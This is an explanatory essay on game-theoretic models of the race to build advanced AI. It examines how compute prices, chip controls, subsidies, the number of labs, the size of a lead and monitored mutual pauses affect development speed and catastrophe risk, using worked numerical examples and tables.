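*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents an early model of how the price of computing power affects an AI race. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' combined performance, as in a lottery contest. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers a loss.

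Raising the price of computing power for everyone makes developers buy less of it, so they do less work on both performance and safety. In the model, whether the outcome is safer depends on three numbers: α is how quickly safety improves with the computing power spent on it, β is the same for performance, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When developers are equal, a higher price makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

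For example, suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of computing power, so the threshold is 1. If θ is 2, a developer that halves both kinds of spending improves its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 41 percent, because its less capable system is so much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the same cut worsens those odds by about 16 percent. Expensive chips slow development in both cases but make it safer only when θ is 2.

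A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely. Its competitors become practically unable to compete, so the developer can stop worrying about performance and use its subsidized computing power for safety. Supporters of widening a lead hope for something similar. But unless θ is low, increasing the subsidy from zero makes disaster more likely at first, and less likely only once the subsidy is large enough. Jensen and colleagues warn against applying intuitions from the extreme case to moderate policies.

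They also consider a developer that already turns computing power into performance twice as efficiently as its rival, and a subsidy that halves one side's price. When θ is moderately high, subsidizing only the stronger developer is best because it relieves the pressure on the likely winner. When θ is higher still, no subsidy is best. When θ is low, a wider gap can do harm by pushing the weaker developer to cut corners.

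Backing the more careful developer isn't reliably safer either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing a developer that thinks safety is expensive over one that thinks it is nearly free helps. When their views are closer, the subsidy can backfire. If the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidizing the less worried one is often better, because it becomes less reckless once it has an advantage and the more worried one won't cut safety much to keep up.

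These results come from solving the model by computer at many chosen settings, not from proofs. The model also doesn't let anyone drop out of the race, and the follower's decision to stay out matters a lot in the all-pay auction.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a later model that also separates speed from safety. Firms divide a limited budget between the two as they race to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival date forward, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many firms there are. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, since firms can then spend more on safety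 as well as speed. Limiting computing power would therefore slow such a race but could make the outcome more dangerous.

Jensen and colleagues note in a footnote that their result about large subsidies holds only if better performance has no value beyond winning. This is the most important qualification for a policy of widening the lead. If a developer would want advanced AI sooner even without a rival, it will put some of its cheap computing power into performance, and the risk of disaster can no longer be made arbitrarily small. A company that sells billions of dollars' worth of AI services each quarter would almost certainly want advanced AI sooner, even without a rival.

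## Races with more than two contestants

An AI race has more than two serious contestants, so suppose a third architect, Cara, also wants the school commission. The commission is worth 100 to Ana, 95 to Ben and 60 to Cara. A lower value has the same effect as a higher cost, so Cara could also represent a lab that pays more for chips.

### Why the third contestant stays out

In an all-pay auction, Cara spends nothing. When two contestants each value the prize more than all the others do, only those two compete, a general result that Baye and colleagues credit to Hillman and Riley. Ana and Ben therefore behave as they would without Cara. Ana is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 95, while Ben stays out 5 percent of the time and otherwise does the same. They spend 47.5 and 45.1 on average, for a total of 92.6.

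Cara stays out because she would have to outspend both Ana and Ben. If she spent 60, which is all the commission is worth to her, she would outspend Ana 63 percent of the time and Ben 65 percent of the time, but both of them only 41 percent of the time. She would therefore win back only about 25 on average. She would also lose money on average if she spent less, and she would still stay out if the commission were worth 94 to her.

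Cutting Cara's value from 60 to 30 therefore changes nothing. Cutting Ben's from 95 to 70 reduces total effort from 92.6 to 59.5 and the average quality of the best plans from 62.5 to 43.2.

However, Cara limits the gain from weakening Ben. If his value drops to 50, she replaces him as Ana's rival and total effort is 48. It stays at 48 even if his value then drops to 10.

When all contestants are equal, adding more doesn't increase total effort in an all-pay auction either. Two equal architects spend 100 in total on average, and so do ten. If three equal architects all follow the same strategy, the best plans are slightly worse than with two (60 instead of 66.7) because the effort is spread over more sets of plans.

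### What changes in a lottery contest

Weaker contestants are harder to drive out of a lottery contest, because even a modest effort has some chance of winning. In equilibrium, if total effort is X, a contestant who values the prize at v puts in X(1 − X/v), or nothing if v is below X. Adding up the efforts of the n contestants who take part gives X = (n − 1)/Σ(1/v), where the sum covers only those contestants.

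When three contestants value winning at 100, 95 and 60, their total effort is 53.8. Cara, who values winning least, contributes 5.6 of that and wins about one time in ten. If her value falls to 30, she drops out and total effort falls to 48.7.

That saves about 9 percent, all of it from Cara. Ana and Ben each spend slightly more once she has gone.

| Value to Ana, Ben and Cara | Total effort, all-pay auction | Expected frontier, all-pay auction | Total effort, lottery contest | Frontier, lottery contest |
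|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 95, 60 | 92.6 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 24.9 |
| 100, 95, 30 | 92.6 | 62.5 | 48.7 | 25.0 |
| 100, 70, 60 | 59.5 | 43.2 | 48.8 | 25.0 |
| 100, 50, 60 | 48.0 | 36.0 | 42.9 | 24.5 |

In the lottery contest, none of these changes has much effect on Ana, who sets the frontier. When Ben weakens, he spends less and Cara spends more.

The two contests also differ in how large a handicap drives a contestant out. Against two equally strong rivals, a third contestant drops out of the all-pay auction if its costs are even slightly higher than theirs, but drops out of the lottery contest only if its costs are at least double theirs.

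### Who the leading contestants are

In late October 2026, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the top score on its index, 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 46 but had the best result on one of the index's nine evaluations.

The lead then changed hands twice in three weeks, each time between American labs. The day after those scores came out, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google first with a score of 59. By November 18, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the top two places and Google's newest model was third, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also put GPT-6.2 Astra first, on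 a separate set of tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance.

The gap looks smaller when ordinary users judge the models. On Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, no Chinese model made the overall top 20 in the week of November 16–22, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly roundup from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came 22nd with 1,488 points, against 1,527 for the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. Under the standard formula for such ratings, Carbon would win only about 56 percent of votes between the two.

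Most estimates of the gap in months compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4–6 months on public benchmarks but 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese labs keep their best models closed, so these figures are only a rough guide to the gap between the United States and China.

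So the leading American lab's closest rivals are other American labs, and Chinese labs are in Cara's position. If the race resembles an all-pay auction, denying Chinese labs chips doesn't change the main contest, which is between American labs. If it resembles a lottery contest, Chinese labs will spend less, but American labs have no reason to slow down.

One reason to be cautious about this conclusion is that positions change quickly. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among AI labs, behind the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai. Less than eight weeks later, it ranked Google first, though it had revised its index in between, which may explain part of the jump. The all-pay result requires contestants to know who the top two are, and in late 2026 nobody could have been confident of that for long.

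Second, a lab's strength in the model depends on how far it would go before winning stopped being worth the effort, which can differ from its current score. A government that expected advanced AI to decide the balance of power might go further than a company seeking profits, so China could be one of the top two even if its labs were some months behind.

### Countries as contestants

Some people think the main contestants are governments, and *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models the race this way. Standard investment theory predicts that investors facing extreme uncertainty will wait, but Tan observes that the United States and China are accelerating. If these two countries are the contestants, American labs are on the same team, and the two-contestant results apply to chip controls after all.

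Fear of China may also explain why the US government lets its labs race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. According to the essay, people who ask why development doesn't stop are usually told that it is an arms race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

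If so, a wider lead over China could slow American labs indirectly, by making officials more willing to regulate them. Unlike with discouragement, the labs would still want to race, and would slow down only because the law required it. A government that widened its lead but did not regulate its labs would get none of this benefit.

Racing to stay ahead could also defeat its own purpose. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and it rejects the assumption, common among supporters of racing, that each country does best by racing whatever the other does. An American push for a bigger lead could therefore strengthen the Chinese effort that officials cite as a reason not to regulate.

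The two races can also happen at the same time. A lab may be competing with another domestic lab for customers while its government worries about China. If domestic competition already has the labs moving as fast as they can, removing the foreign threat won't slow them down without regulation.

### When winning matters more than profit

Governments, and perhaps some labs, may also care more about winning than making money. Suppose each architect wants the best chance of success and is content to break even. Suppose also that the school might reject every design, so that Ana succeeds with probability x/(20 + x + y), where x is her spending and y is the other architects' total spending.

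Ana breaks even when total spending reaches 80. Ben, who values the commission at 95, breaks even at 75, and Cara at 40. Ana therefore spends 80, and the others stay out because they would lose money at any level of spending.

Ana is the only active contestant here, yet she spends as much as she can afford. Weakening Ben or Cara has no effect, because she isn't spending to beat them. Only a measure that affects Ana herself can slow her down. For example, a 10 percent tax on the value of the prize would cut her spending to 70.

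If Ana cared about profit and had no rivals, she would spend only about 25. But if Ben still cared mainly about winning, he would then enter and spend about 70, while Ana would spend about 5. A leader that relaxes can therefore bring a determined follower back into the race.

### How the number of labs changes their speed

In the all-pay auction, adding an equal third contestant doesn't raise total effort. Gan's model of American AI labs gives a very different result.

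Each lab in the model has its own supply of computing power. It puts 5 percent into safety research, chooses how much to put into making its AI more capable, and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab stands to gain. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a basic value, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times the basic value.

Each lab's chance of winning the prize depends on when all the labs finish, according to a rule called a logit contest. If lab n finishes after Tₙ months, its chance of winning is e^(−κTₙ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all labs. The number κ measures how decisive an earlier finish is. Gan sets it at 0.075, so a lab that finishes a year before a rival is about 2.5 times as likely to win as that rival. A lab that finishes a year before both of its two rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning.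 Only the gaps between finishing dates matter, so if every lab finished a month earlier, no lab's chances would change.

| Race | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three labs, half the decisiveness | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three labs, twice the decisiveness | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

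Gan chose κ so that three labs would spend 50 percent, which makes that row an input. The other rows show how the model responds when one assumption changes.

Adding labs speeds up the race for two reasons. Each lab has more rivals from which it can take the prize, and each is responsible for a smaller share of the total danger, so it worries less about the danger its own speed creates. Gan expresses this as the reduction in cumulative hazard a lab would demand before accepting another month of delay. Cumulative hazard is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. The required reduction is 5 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four.

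In the model, if the third lab were Chinese and a chip ban removed it, the other two would take almost ten months longer. But there are already at least three strong American labs, and the model offers much less support for compute denial if Chinese labs are fourth or fifth. Going from five labs to four has no effect, because both races are already at the 95 percent ceiling.

The ten-month delay also depends heavily on how Gan counts danger. In the main version, total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are, so when one lab leaves, each remaining lab accounts for more of it. Gan also considers a version in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. Its formula requires a reduction of 7.5 percent with two labs, 8.25 percent with three and 8 percent with four. Two labs would then take about 20 months instead of 27.7, and four would go slightly slower than three. It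 seems more natural to assume that an extra lab adds danger, so the smaller effect may be more realistic.

In a related calculation with a similar result, Gan holds one of the three labs to almost no capability research and lets the others respond. The other two cut research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, which delays them by only about two months under the model's formula for finishing dates. Restricting one lab has little effect when the other two are still close to each other.

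Halving decisiveness slows the labs far more. A year's lead then multiplies a lab's odds by about 1.6 instead of 2.5, and the three labs take 29.4 months. Gan suggests that being first matters less when customers can easily switch to a later model. A government could therefore try to slow its own labs by making first place less valuable, without making any of them stronger or weaker.

The US government could also limit speed directly, but it hasn't done so. In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and outside audits. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it doesn't limit each lab's research spending. It might even speed up research. In Gan's model, when every lab must use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, the labs raise the share used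 for capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe still falls, but only to about 54 percent.

All the labs in Gan's model are identical and domestic, so none of these results directly tests a lead over a foreign rival. Each lab also keeps the research share it first picks, so it can't ease off after pulling ahead or speed up after falling behind.

### Splitting the same resources among more firms

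In Gan's model, each additional lab brings its own chips. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead assume that firms divide a fixed pool of resources, which may be more realistic while chips are scarce. In their model, when more firms share the pool, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety. AI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

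In their model, each firm also expects to benefit from developing artificial general intelligence only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Firms keep racing above that level, even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

This is a problem for the idea of discouragement. In the all-pay auction, Cara can walk away and lose nothing, but a firm that expects to suffer from its rivals' mistakes can still be harmed after it quits. Making it less likely to win may therefore not be enough to persuade it to stop.

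Above the critical number of firms, giving every firm more resources also makes a catastrophe more likely instead of less. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A chip ban would reduce the number of competitors if it drove a foreign firm out, but not if it only made the firm poorer.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about what a single firm can do. In their model, if one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, when three labs are evenly matched and one slows slightly, the others also slow if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's basic value, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times that value, so a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others.

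## How long a lead lasts and what it allows

In most of the contests discussed so far, each contestant chose its effort once, without seeing what the other would do. But AI developers watch each other's releases and revise their plans over the years. A follower that sees it has fallen behind may give up or find a way to overtake, and the leader's best response depends on which it expects.

### When a small lead ends the race

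Suppose the school commission now goes to whichever architect finishes a set of plans first. Ana and Ben take turns, and each can see how far the other has got. On each turn an architect can do nothing, complete one stage for $15,000, or rush through two stages for $40,000. The commission is still worth $100,000 to each of them. *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) describes a race with these rules and slightly different costs.

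If both have two stages left and it is Ana's turn, she has to rush through both, which costs her $40,000. If she completed only one, Ben would rush through both of his and win. But if Ben has three stages left, he can't finish on his next turn, so Ana can complete one stage at a time and spend only $30,000. Ben does nothing, because Ana would still finish first if he tried to close the gap.

With that one-stage lead, Ana works at exactly the pace she would choose if Ben didn't exist. Harris and Vickers find much the same in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), which studies the more general race that Osborne simplifies. The winner often behaves as if it were the only contestant, and any effect a rival has on its behavior lasts only for the first stage.

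*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) explains that being ahead depends on how much each contestant values the prize, how patient each is and how efficiently each works, as well as on distance from the finish. Suppose that progress rises with the square root of spending and that both contestants are equally patient. By the equations in Vickers's thesis, a contestant who values the prize four times as much as its rival can start almost twice as far from the finish and still make the rival give up. A country that cared far more about advanced AI than its rival could therefore stay in the race and see the rival quit, even if it were behind in capability.

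A small lead can make a follower give up even when luck helps decide who wins. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, models two firms seeking the same discovery, one of which started slightly earlier. Each firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has spent on research. The patent is worth enough to cover one firm's research, but not the research of two firms that both continue until one succeeds. The follower quits at the start, although its chance of winning would be almost as good as the leader's if it stayed in.

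The follower quits because it can foresee that it would have to quit later. Research loses money at first and becomes worthwhile as a firm gains experience. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to reach the point where staying in pays even against an active rival. From then on the leader would never quit, so the follower would have to. The follower therefore has no reason to spend money on the race in the meantime.

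This makes discouragement much stronger than in a one-round contest, where a small head start barely changes the follower's spending. But if AI development worked this way, Chinese labs would already have stopped in response to the existing American lead, and they have not.

### Luck, secrecy and overtaking

The follower in that race quits because it can never gain more experience than the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a follower may keep competing if it has some chance of becoming the favorite. In one version, the firms must make a preliminary invention before they can work on the final one. A lucky follower can make the preliminary invention first, and may then force the former leader out.

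Secrecy has a similar effect. Suppose Ana and Ben now work at the same time and learn of each other's progress only at the end of each month. Ana has one stage left and Ben has two. If they finish in the same month with equal amounts of work done, each has an even chance of getting the commission. Ana wants to do her last stage at the ordinary pace, but if Ben expected that, he would rush and catch up.

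At the costs above, the model predicts that when Ben is one stage behind, he gives up half the time and rushes half the time, while Ana rushes 20 percent of the time. If he were two stages behind, he would always give up, because she would learn of any attempt to catch up while she was still ahead. Doubling the commission's value wouldn't change that, but with a one-stage gap it would raise how often Ana rushes from 20 to 60 percent and how often Ben gives up from 50 to 75 percent. Halving the delay before each learns of the other's progress halves the lead at which the follower always gives up.

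A follower is easier to discourage when everyone's progress is visible, but AI developers hide much of theirs. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the gap between the capabilities firms have released and those they have internally. In the model, a firm can build a bigger lead before anyone responds if rivals take longer to see its new capabilities, which makes joint restraint harder to sustain.

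Vickers also models a race in which luck matters at every stage. The first contestant to complete three stages wins. Each chooses how intensively to do research at every moment, and more intensive research is likely to complete the next stage sooner. Costs rise with the square of intensity, so doubling it quadruples the cost. The table gives the results for a prize of 100. Only the relative sizes of the research rates matter, and the last column is derived from them.

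| Stages left (leader, follower) | Leader's research rate | Follower's research rate | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 30.8 | 19.0 | 77% |
| 2, 2 | 35.9 | 35.9 | 50% |
| 1, 3 | 17.0 | 6.9 | 94% |
| 1, 2 | 37.8 | 25.0 | 80% |
| 1, 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 50% |

Neither side quits, even when the follower has a 6 percent chance of winning, because a little research costs little and might win the race. The leader works harder than the follower, whereas in the one-round all-pay auction with a head start, the follower spent at least as much as the leader. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, and Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, also find that the leader works harder and that both sides speed up when the gap closes.

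The effect of a lead also depends on how it comes about. In this model, holding the follower back slows the frontier, but moving the leader forward by the same amount does not. If each contestant has two stages left and one completes a stage, its research rate rises slightly, from 35.9 to 37.8. If each has one stage left and one is set back a stage, the other's rate drops from 66.7 to 37.8, and a second setback to the follower would reduce it to 17.0.

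In Vickers's model, a contestant without a rival would barely work at all. AI developers' effort would fall less steeply, because they would still have customers to work for.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had pairs of people compete in laboratory patent races and varied who started ahead. Average effort was highest when the two competitors were level, which fits the general pattern.

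The AI race looks more like these races than like one that ends as soon as someone has a small lead. First place changed hands twice in three weeks in the autumn of 2026, so overtaking is possible, at least among American labs. Companies also know only roughly what their rivals are training. A modest increase in the American lead would therefore probably discourage Chinese labs a little rather than drive them out of the race.

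A lead can give the leader time to pause even when the follower never slows down. In one equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower always races, while the leader moves a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up. Development has no direct cost in that model and more capability always brings more profit, so the follower saves nothing by stopping.

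### Why a six-month lead can last a year

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much time. The follower is six months behind and always develops AI as fast as it can. It makes progress in two ways: through its own research, and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up knowledge developed by the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. In the simplest version,

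follower's speed = a + δG,

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month.

For example, suppose the leader gains 10 points of capability a month and is 60 points ahead, which is a six-month lead. The follower gains 2 points a month from its own research and 8 from diffusion, so it keeps pace. If the leader then stops, the follower's progress slows as the gap shrinks, because it has less left to learn from the leader. At a gap of 30 points it gains only 6 points a month, and just before it draws level it gains little more than 2. After six months it is still about 19 points behind. It takes about twelve months to catch up, rather than the six it would need if it kept gaining 10 points a month.

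The catch-up time, which is how long the follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped, is

T* = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ.

Here δ is 8/60, so δG/a is 4 and the catch-up time is just over 12 months. If the follower learned nothing from the leader and moved at a constant speed, its catch-up time would equal the original six-month lead.

In Gan's full model, the follower's own research also speeds up as its computing power grows and as better AI systems help with the work. Diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and calculated how much diffusion would reconcile them. Because Gan fitted the diffusion figures to a scenario rather than measuring them, the model explains how a six-month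 lead could last a year but isn't evidence that the actual lead would.

The answer also depends on the starting lead. In the constant-speed version, a 12-month catch-up time requires diffusion to supply 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, and 58 percent if it is eight.

A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the example, if the leader slows from 10 points a month to 4, the gap shrinks and levels off at 15 points, because at that gap the follower also gains 4 points a month. The leader remains ahead, but the time the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped falls from 12 months to about five. If the leader gains less than the 2 points a month that the follower gains from its own research, the follower eventually overtakes it.

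In the full model, the leader needs to put only about 0.86 percent of its computing power into capability research to stay ahead indefinitely, compared with 50 percent at full speed. The share is so small because the follower's own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its computing power. A follower with more chips of its own would leave the leader much less room to slow down.

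### What widening the lead buys

Gan then tests three ways of widening the lead. The first cuts the speed of the follower's own research by 25 percent, and the second halves the growth of its research capacity. Both represent hardware restrictions. The third halves diffusion, which represents better security for the leader's research methods.

The table gives the modeled chance of a global catastrophe if the leader pauses at the start and uses the time for safety research. Without a pause, the chance is 80 percent. All these figures assume that the danger ends once the first country finishes developing AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

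| Change to the follower | Catch-up time (months) | Catastrophe risk, 12-month pause | Catastrophe risk, longest pause that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29% | 29% |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 | 28% | 24% |
| Own research speed cut by 25 percent | 13.5 | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 25% | 18% |

Cutting the follower's own speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months, which is not much for a severe restriction. Gan assumes diminishing returns, so that cut would require taking away about 44 percent of the follower's research chips. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months. The model leaves out the cost and feasibility of either policy.

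Most of the modeled benefit comes from the leader pausing for longer. If the leader's pause stays at 12 months, cutting the follower's speed reduces the risk by about one point. If the leader extends the pause by the extra month and a half to do safety research, the risk falls by another four points. Halving diffusion lowers the risk by 4.4 points directly and by another 6.9 points through the longer pause.

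How the leader uses its time matters more than how much time it has. If it pauses for 12 months but uses all its computing power to serve customers instead of for safety research, the modeled risk is 71 percent rather than 29 percent. A badly timed slowdown can be worse than none. Gan considers a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk would exceed a ceiling. With the follower left out of the calculation, the rule reduces the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent. With the follower racing, it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows late in the process and spends more time at the most dangerous levels of capability while the follower catches up.

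A longer development period also makes the same lead less useful. If development took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the follower could still catch a halted leader in 12 months, but the best-timed pause would leave a 49 percent risk instead of 29 percent.

In all these cases, Gan assumes that the follower races at full speed, whether or not the race is still worth the money. The follower would spend just as much on research if it were three years behind. The leader also slows down by assumption, not because a weaker rival gives it less reason to race. The model therefore supports the argument that a lead can provide time for safety, but it doesn't test whether a wider lead discourages anyone from racing.

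### How long a mutual pause can last

A pause could last longer if the follower agreed to stop too, but each country would then have to worry about the other secretly resuming work. If the follower cheated, the leader would have until the follower caught up to find out and restart. Gan defines the response window as the catch-up time minus the time a restart takes.

The window shrinks during the pause, even if both countries obey the agreement and the visible gap stays the same, because computing power keeps growing. A secret program that begins in the second year has many more chips than one that begins on the first day, so it covers the same gap faster. After 12 months, the window has fallen to 8.6 months. Inspectors who need ten months to discover cheating would have been quick enough at the start of the pause, but would now be too late.

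Gan uses invented payoffs to show how much monitoring this requires. Each country values a mutual pause at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If inspectors catch a country cheating within the window, the other country restarts and the cheater gets only the 1.0 from an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 32 percent. If the window is shorter, inspectors have less time to reach that level of detection.

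| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Detection rate needed (percent a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7 |

At the monitoring costs Gan assumes, neither country would pay for a rate above about 5.6 percent, because monitoring would then cost it more than the pause was worth. The agreement would therefore last 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep it going until at least month 31.8, and doubling the cost would prevent it from starting. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only 10.9 months. By the same equations, a pause that also stopped the follower from adding chips would keep its window from shrinking.

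These dates assume that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out a full 36-month pause, the follower would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting. A secret advance would then be worth much less, unless the follower could do something decisive while ahead.

A wide lead helps an agreement because it leaves more time to respond to cheating. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader and learned nothing from the leader, it would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12.0. Deterring it would therefore take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries couldn't sustain an agreement at Gan's baseline cost, but they could at half that cost. If they were also equal in capability, any secret advance would immediately put the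 cheating country ahead, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating unless a breakout needed a substantial lead to be decisive.

Compute denial would make a verified agreement easier to maintain, which is a better argument for it than the extra weeks of unilateral pause. But a wider lead could also make the follower less willing to keep the agreement. Gan's main example assumes that each country would have half the control over advanced AI after an open race, and that a mutual pause would preserve those shares. If the leader's share is 55 percent instead, the follower gains less from the pause and more from a successful secret advance, and the agreement lasts 10.8 months instead of 18.9. At 60 percent, it lasts 2.9 months. Gan doesn't connect these shares to the size of the lead, so we can't tell from the model whether a wider lead would lengthen or shorten an agreement.

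## When a catastrophe would strike everyone

A race can become cheaper and more dangerous at the same time, for instance if both developers save money by skipping safety tests. So a wider lead that reduces spending may not reduce the chance of a shared catastrophe, in which one contestant's technology harms all of them.

### Why close races looked dangerous

The usual reason for expecting a lead to help comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman on which several later models build. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates its model. Each developer has a capability, which reflects its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The developer with the highest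 score always wins, as in an all-pay auction. The winner's safety is then the chance that its system causes no disaster, and the loser's has no effect on anyone.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. If e is 0.4, a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as a disaster, so losing to that rival is worth 0.6.

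Suppose e is 0.8, the leader's capability is 0.2 higher than the follower's, and both know this. The leader can be 0.2 safer than the follower and still match its score. For the follower, winning with a safety level of s is worth s, while losing is worth a fifth of the leader's safety level. It therefore keeps cutting safety to try to win until its own level is a fifth of the leader's, and beyond that point it would rather lose. Both conditions hold only when the leader chooses 0.25 and the follower chooses 0.05. The leader wins, and its safety level of 0.25 means a 75 percent chance of disaster.

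The leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. When e is 0.8, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety to 0.5, and a lead of 0.8 rules out disaster. If the developers are tied, neither can take any precaution without losing, so disaster is certain.

Adding developers raises the risk of disaster because it narrows the gap between the top two. If each developer's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.6, Bova and colleagues' formula gives an average disaster risk of 75 percent with two developers and 87.5 percent with five.

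This is a very direct argument for widening a lead, but the leader's safety also depends on enmity, which the policy might change. If chip restrictions raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.25 but also raised enmity from 0.8 to 1, the leader would be no safer.

### What the follower does when it falls behind

Emery, Park and Trager (2022) consider two of these assumptions extreme: that the higher score always wins, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, their preliminary draft of an article published in 2024, first adds luck, so that a higher score only improves a developer's odds of winning, by an amount that depends on the race's decisiveness.

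The table shows solutions to their equations for an enmity of 0.9 and a decisiveness of 10. At that decisiveness, a developer whose score is 0.1 higher wins 73 percent of the time. The last column shows the result if the developer with the higher score always wins.

| Leader's capability lead | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster | Chance of disaster without luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
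| 0 | 22% | 22% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 35% | 18% | 71% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 18% | 53% | 44% |
| 1 | 99% | 21% | 9% | 0% |

The follower cuts safety as it falls behind, but only from 22 to 18 percent, and the leader's extra care more than makes up for it. Luck makes an even race safer because cutting safety no longer guarantees a win, but it makes an uneven race more dangerous because the follower sometimes wins with a far less safe system. At a lead of 0.5, the follower wins about 19 percent of the time, and those wins account for 16 of the 53 percentage points of risk.

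The leader also has to know that it is ahead. Emery and colleagues compare a race in which everyone knows everyone's capability with one in which each developer knows only its own. In the second race, a developer with middling capability can't tell whether it could be careful and still win. In one of their simulations, revealing everyone's capability makes the race safer when decisiveness is below about 6. Above that, it makes the race more dangerous, because developers that discover they are close in capability cut safety sharply.

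A wider lead reduces the danger in some models but not all. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race that unfolds over time. As Emery and colleagues describe it, a wider lead lowers the risk of disaster when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, probably because a follower who considers defeat almost as bad as disaster has little to lose by gambling. This matters for the United States and China because people who favor a wider lead often describe defeat in that rivalry as intolerable.

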